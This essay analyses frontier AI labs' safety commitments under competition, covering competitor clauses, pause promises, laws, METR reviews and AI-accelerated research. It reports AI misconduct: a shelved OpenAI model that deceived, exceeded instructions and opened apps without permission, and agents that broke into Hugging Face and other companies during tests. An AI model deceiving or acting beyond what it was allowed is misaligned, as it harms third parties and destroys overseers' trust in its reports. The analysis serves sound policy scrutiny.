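METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before the 2026 revisions, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*) and xAI (*Risk Management Framework*). None of the twelve is Chinese, so the list does not include Z.ai or Moonshot, which later released the open models closest to Mythos. A lab with a competitor clause may end up adjusting to companies that had published no comparable promises.

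### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI explained its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
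- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI gave little reason for the clause beyond the need to respond to changes at the frontier. It noted in the framework that a growing number of labs were producing frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

The clause applies only if the rival has released its model and the model's safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's. It could not have justified the sale of GPT-5.5, for example, because the comparable model at the time was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was restricting more tightly.

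But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Outsiders can easily check only whether it has made a public announcement. To check whether OpenAI's safeguards are still better than a rival's, outsiders would have to test both. Even the UK's AI Security Institute could not confirm that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained a stronger promise. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company could keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic later said that this commitment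 did not depend on whether other developers did the same.

Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) called the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem, because the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

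Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the change, argued that such specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. If a lab withdraws a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, rivals have little reason to rely on its next one, though Karnofsky may be right that a rigid promise can lead to a bad decision.

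Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three promises about competitors. Two are promises to delay, and they apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

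The remaining promise is broader but weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor has weak protections, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

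After readers raised the point, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It did not revise its policy to do so, since it still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

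Anthropic also set rules for cases where it goes ahead partly because other labs' models are already dangerous. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also admit when its own models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the total. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

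These rules would make it harder to relax standards quietly, and OpenAI has published nothing as detailed about how it would apply its own clause. But a company can also loosen its commitments by amending its policy, without invoking a competitor clause. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust but does not need its consent.

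### Does one lab's restraint make a difference?

The argument for taking rivals into account is based on marginal risk, the labs' term for how much more dangerous the world becomes when one more lab offers a capability that people can already get elsewhere. If a rival sells the same capability with weaker safeguards, attackers can use the rival's model. A lab that holds back would then lose money and influence while preventing almost no harm.

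This assumes that the rival's model is a substitute for the lab's own, which depends on the task. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but was still behind the leading models on long attacks. A lab that relaxed all its hacking safeguards because of GLM-5.3 would give attackers help with long attacks that they could not get from GLM-5.3.

Attackers must also be able to use the rival's model more easily. The argument is strongest when the rival has published the weights, since attackers can then run the model without its filters. If both models run on their developers' servers with filters, the second model gives another chance to an attacker who failed against the first.

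The argument is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal who already has one good hacking model may gain little from another, but if a lab loses control of its own AI, the existence of a rival's AI doesn't reduce the damage. Suppose three labs each have an independent 5% risk of such an accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 14%, and it falls to just under 10% if one lab stops. Anthropic's rules on added risk don't limit the argument to misuse.

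The disadvantages of restraint must also outweigh whatever safety it provides. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to Constantin, and a competitor without it can use that capacity for other work. But Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public for only two months, which is too short to show how far a long pause would set it back, so its fear of losing influence is plausible but unproven.

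The least convincing assumption is that rivals will behave the same way whatever the lab does. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to take a risk after their rival took one. Good practices seem to spread between labs too. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

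Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. This is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the claim. But if he is right that a lab's good practices can spread to its rivals, its bad ones probably can too. A lab that relaxes its safeguards should then count its rivals' likely response as part of the risk it adds.

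### How three labs can lower their standards together

Suppose labs A, B and C sell models with the same hacking ability, and a determined attacker has a 5% chance of getting past each lab's safeguards. If the attacker tries all three and the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

Strict filters annoy customers, so each lab would like to relax its own. Each follows a modest-sounding rule that its safeguards may fail up to two percentage points more often than those of the rival with the weakest safeguards.

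| Step | A | B | C | Attacker succeeds against at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| A relaxes | 7% | 5% | 5% | 16.1% |
| B relaxes | 7% | 9% | 5% | 19.6% |
| C relaxes | 7% | 9% | 11% | 24.7% |
| A relaxes again | 13% | 9% | 11% | 29.5% |
| B relaxes again | 13% | 15% | 11% | 34.2% |
| C relaxes again | 13% | 15% | 17% | 38.6% |

The attacker's chance has nearly tripled, although no lab went more than two percentage points beyond its weakest rival. The rule also allows a third round. If the labs had instead measured themselves against the original 5%, none could have gone above 7%, and the attacker's chance could not have risen above 19.6%.

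OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would prevent this particular slide, because the first lab to relax would become the least protective. But suppose C has no such rule and lets its failure rate rise to 20% while A and B stay at 5%. The attacker's chance of success is then 27.8%. A and B could both let their failure rates rise to 19% and still be more protective than C, but the attacker's chance would rise to 47.5%.

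OpenAI also promises not to meaningfully increase the overall risk. That would rule out the move to 19% if OpenAI counted every model an attacker could try, but not if it assumed that all attackers would use C's model anyway. OpenAI has not publicly applied the clause in a way that shows how it calculates added risk.

The added-risk argument would be right if C published its weights and its safeguards were easy to remove, because an attacker able to run the model would then succeed whatever A and B did. Even then, A's and B's filters would hinder amateurs who could not afford the hardware.

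### What the law requires

Some of these promises now have legal force. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the company must review its risk assessment and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release it.

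The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in less than seven minutes at the $81 billion annual rate that Parekh reported for November.

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on how much computing power was used in training. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Signatories, including Anthropic, must complete a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion if turnover stayed at November's rate for a full year.

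European rules therefore come much closer to making "no release without adequate safeguards" a duty. They are less clear about models that a lab has not put on general sale. In April, CMS questioned whether the EU had any authority over Mythos Preview, and said Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the firm thought Project Glasswing probably did not count as such testing.

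The labs keep their legal obligations apart from their voluntary promises. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both laws. This framework applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it has no competitor clause. OpenAI says in it that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model will evade human oversight.

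OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in its Preparedness Framework, which the company reserves for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so its promises to delay while it is ahead are in its voluntary policy. The companies' competitor clauses can't weaken their legal duties, but both companies have left their strongest promises out of those duties.

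OpenAI can also amend the legal document. It has to give its reasons and publish any material change within 30 days, and its lawyers oversee the process. A lab could still relax its standards because of a rival if it explained the change and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

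## Have safety commitments held under competition?

Counting broken promises would be a misleading way to judge whether safety commitments have held under competition. A lab that promised not to release models above some level of danger may have kept its promise only because none of its models came close, which does not show how it would behave under pressure. A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it applies. It is more useful to look at what a promise required once it applied, and what the lab gave up to keep it.

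### Restraint with a price

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day, so OpenAI probably did not plan the decision as publicity.

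OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, and two related models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed a better flagship model by less than two months.

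Deception is also a defect to customers, since businesses don't want an AI agent to lie about its results or open applications without permission. Hacking ability is different, because security firms will pay for it. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that it will give up a launch date when a model behaves badly, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a well-behaved model that was too powerful.

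No published threshold required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The model failed the company's own standards for behaviour, but the thresholds in its framework concern weapons, hacking and self-improving AI. Anthropic's thresholds did not require it to withhold Mythos either. Both labs held back voluntarily, which is admirable but gives outsiders little to rely on, since either could have released its model without breaking a specific promise.

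Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended his company's record in October after criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including the delay to Mythos, very strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic with little choice in several cases. Most of the list also concerns things Anthropic chose to do, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether it keeps its promises.

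OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelved model supports this. Still, OpenAI launched two flagship models between September and November, so the slowdown was relative to a very fast schedule. Outsiders can't measure it without knowing the original launch dates.

### When OpenAI had promised to halt

OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model until it had settled on safeguards could have been very expensive to keep. Its forthcoming Astra model tested that promise in August 2026.

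X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it had paused parts of Astra's development, after internal tests found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. According to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It was responding to the discovery in July that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

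OpenAI paused parts of the Astra project but did not halt it. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release even after the Critical classification, and OpenAI launched it in September. OpenAI could argue that in early August it only suspected a Critical rating, and that it had settled on safeguards by the time it confirmed one. But someone who took the promise literally would have expected all further training to stop as soon as there was good reason to suspect a Critical rating.

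OpenAI put itself at a disadvantage by interrupting work on its most important product while competitors continued theirs. But it kept a narrower promise than many readers of the framework would have thought it had made. The word "halt" did not specify how much work had to stop or who would decide when it could resume.

### Promises that demanded little

Other commitments have required mainly staff time from the labs. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. The assessment was practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might impose later. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and it was published alongside an internal review and one by METR.

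Anthropic now produces risk reports regularly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the second, a 186-page document covering February to July. Anthropic had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It kept its risk estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models now did so well on its best tests that it could learn little about their limits from the scores.

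Few developers disclose this much about themselves. But a lab that finds low risk can publish its report and still launch, so publishing these reports hasn't yet required Anthropic to choose between its safety policy and its business. The promise will be harder to keep when honest reporting means disclosing a high risk.

### Late reports and shorter tests

Some lapses in 2025 were more serious. In 2023, leading American labs had promised the White House that they would publish safety information about significant new models. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers also promised to be transparent with the public about how they managed severe risks.

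Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had called the March version experimental, but that is a poor excuse for the delay because the public could already use the model. Still, the delay was only three weeks, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

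OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. OpenAI may have been right about the danger, but its decision shows how much safety reporting depends on a lab's own view of which models are significant.

xAI missed a date that it had set itself. After publishing a draft safety framework in February 2025, it said it would finish a revised version within three months, but did not publish one until August. When critics noticed that Grok 4 had no safety report at launch, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to check for several weeks. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, yet it was missing from METR's later list.

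In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had only days to test some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The article linked this to OpenAI's wish to keep its lead over competitors. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation speeds up running a fixed set of questions, but it saves less time when experts are looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI had not promised a minimum testing period, so it could cut the time sharply without breaking a commitment.

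Anthropic itself disclosed its worst known lapses. According to ai.rud.is, the company reported in August that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems from the same disclosure. In one instance, AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of the reasoning that guides its decisions.

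These were failures of safety practice, and the classifier gap affected protections that Anthropic had told the public it was using. But the number of disclosed lapses is a poor basis for ranking labs, because a lab that looks for its own mistakes and publishes them will have more known failures than one that does neither.

### What happened before release

Most safety commitments cover models that a lab is about to sell, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside the labs. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warn that labs often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used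 on public versions.

A lab has a good reason to remove safeguards in a test, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Removing them doesn't necessarily break a promise. But the test then has to be isolated, and in these cases the isolation failed. Chan also argued that the safety tests labs publish before a launch may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model.

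### Changing the promise in time

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the clearest case of a lab rewriting a commitment before having to act on it. By Anthropic's account, the situation that would have required a pause had not yet arisen, so the company did not break the promise. But people who had relied on the promise were left with less protection than they expected, just as it was becoming more relevant.

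Calvin criticized this change and objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contained no binding provisions on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which tests or safeguards will work in a year, but it would be easier to accept if someone outside the company had to agree to each change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Revised thresholds aren't always weaker, and better tests or a better understanding of the danger can justify them. But each revision makes it harder to compare a lab's conduct with its original promises, and a lab that revises its policy several times in a few months will rarely violate the latest version.

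### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

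METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the August report's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the report's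 public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A verdict of "low risk" is much weaker evidence of safety if the method would often give the same verdict about a dangerous model. Suppose, hypothetically, that one new model in ten is dangerous and that every safe model is judged low risk. If the lab's methods catch nine out of ten dangerous models, about 1% of the models judged low risk are dangerous. If they catch only three out of ten, the figure is about 7%. Agreement about today's models is therefore little reassurance about the next ones. Limited capability also provides some protection, but every lab is working hard to make its models more capable.

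The October review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic announced much wider access for a team of six from METR on 15 October. The team received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis.

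METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply once it had better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while its private central estimate was just below double and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

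Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the call was. METR's finding shows that a lab can describe a borderline result as a comfortable one, and that outsiders may notice only if they can read the internal version. It doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a promise, since "plausible" is well short of proof.

Anthropic also kept the right to redact confidential information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell AI models, but readers still couldn't check most of that evidence themselves.

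### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details of what they had done, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

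The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

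Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety, to judge between the two accounts.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the episode exposes a weakness in outside scrutiny. Evaluators depend on employees who know where the problems are, and the company being evaluated decides what those employees may share. Since OpenAI did not say how the three had broken its rules, their former colleagues may well share less than the rules allow. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

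OpenAI had allowed a good deal of scrutiny before then. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Competitors may find this kind of openness easier when they all accept it at once, because none is exposing its weaknesses alone.

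### Can researchers score compliance?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 scored zero.

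The score measures what companies disclose. A company could protect its weights well and still get zero if it published nothing about how, which it might have good security reasons not to do. A low score means that outsiders can't confirm compliance, which is a serious problem in itself but doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies kept them.

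Neither study tests how labs behave when keeping a promise would put them at a disadvantage. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this would be difficult to test, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Even good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught a model to do well on them without making it safer. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence before anyone discusses verifying their compliance.

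### Was competition the cause?

A lab may break a safety commitment during a race for reasons other than competition, such as missing a deadline because it is disorganised or changing a policy because it has learned something. To blame competition, we would want evidence that the lab knew of a rival's move and changed its plans because of it, and that no new evidence about the danger would explain the change equally well. Internal messages would be the best source. Comparisons could also help, for example if they showed that a lab cut its testing time only for models with a close competitor.

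Few of the cases come with evidence of that quality.

| Case | Evidence that rivals mattered | Other explanation | Was competition a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | It cited competition and the danger of stopping alone | Rigid promises can lead to bad decisions | Yes, by its own account |
| Anthropic redacts METR's evidence | It said the information could speed up other developers | None given | Yes, though it broke no promise |
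| OpenAI shortens its tests | Press reports linked this to keeping its lead | Automated tests are faster | Probably, at least in part |
| Google publishes a model card late | The timing of the launch | It considered the release experimental | Unproven |
| xAI misses its framework deadline | None beyond the general race | Disorganisation or low priority | Unproven |
| Anthropic overlooks a gap in its classifiers | None | An unnoticed error | No sign of it |
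| OpenAI dismisses three researchers | They say it put corporate interests first | OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information | Disputed |

In the two clearest cases, the company gave competition as its reason and did not break a promise that was in force. This pattern may reflect what companies admit as much as what they do. A lab that rewrites its policy has to justify the change, and pressure from less careful rivals is a respectable justification. But a lab has no reason to explain a test it quietly skips, so competition may have caused some of the unproven lapses without leaving public evidence.

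Labs have sometimes held back despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was earning more and both companies were releasing models quickly. By late September, as Cotra notes, both had also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. They did so after their own models had broken into other companies' systems, which suggests that labs are more willing to accept a delay after an embarrassing incident than when the danger is only predicted.

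## How did the labs respond when the capability was AI research itself?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model, although no incident had forced it to. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. OpenAI published its own proposals within hours.

### A danger inside the lab

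Anthropic could limit the danger from Mythos by choosing who used it, because the threat came from outsiders with bad intentions. Restricting outside access doesn't work for a model that can do AI research, because the lab itself is the user. The model can help the lab build a stronger one before any customer has access to either.

An unreleased model can also cause trouble directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused that access. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and better monitoring.

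Restraint also has different consequences here. A lab that keeps a hacking model from its customers loses sales, but one that keeps its best model from its own researchers slows down its next model, and perhaps the one after that. A lab that does use its best model may extend its lead, whereas Anthropic's lead in hacking disappeared within weeks. OpenAI is openly pursuing this capability. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it said that part of its first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and it also called for shared international standards.

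### How much faster was Anthropic moving?

The best outside evidence came from METR on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

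METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

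METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, and without AI would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

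The evidence that Anthropic was speeding up is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. At 1.1 times the old pace, few people would notice a difference, while at 2.9 times Anthropic would fit almost three years of progress into one. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways. Competitors learned that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the redactions kept them from learning much about how.

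Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. A lab can meet this threshold by observing such a speed-up or by expecting one. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This is unusually early to declare a danger, and it made the question of whether Anthropic would slow down for something it only expected more pressing.

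### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and thought every frontier lab should act as if this had happened to them.

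Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. By 2026, researchers had plenty to study. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to work on alignment. He used the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

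He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

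Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two depended on people it did not control.

Amodei went further in the essay of 30 November, writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

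Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it.

*真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists other measures from the essay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Of these measures, limiting internal use responds most directly to a danger inside the lab.

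Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a new model and would now spend its computing power on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The timing fits that suspicion, since Anthropic later published data that included an unreleased internal model dated November, the month the delay began. But a lab between training runs would have no need to reassign more than 100 people from its most competitive teams, and those transfers may prove a greater sacrifice than the delay. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's original training schedule could settle the question.

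### How much time would the delays buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but thought its measures were too small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model suggests that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training with any better methods it has found by then.

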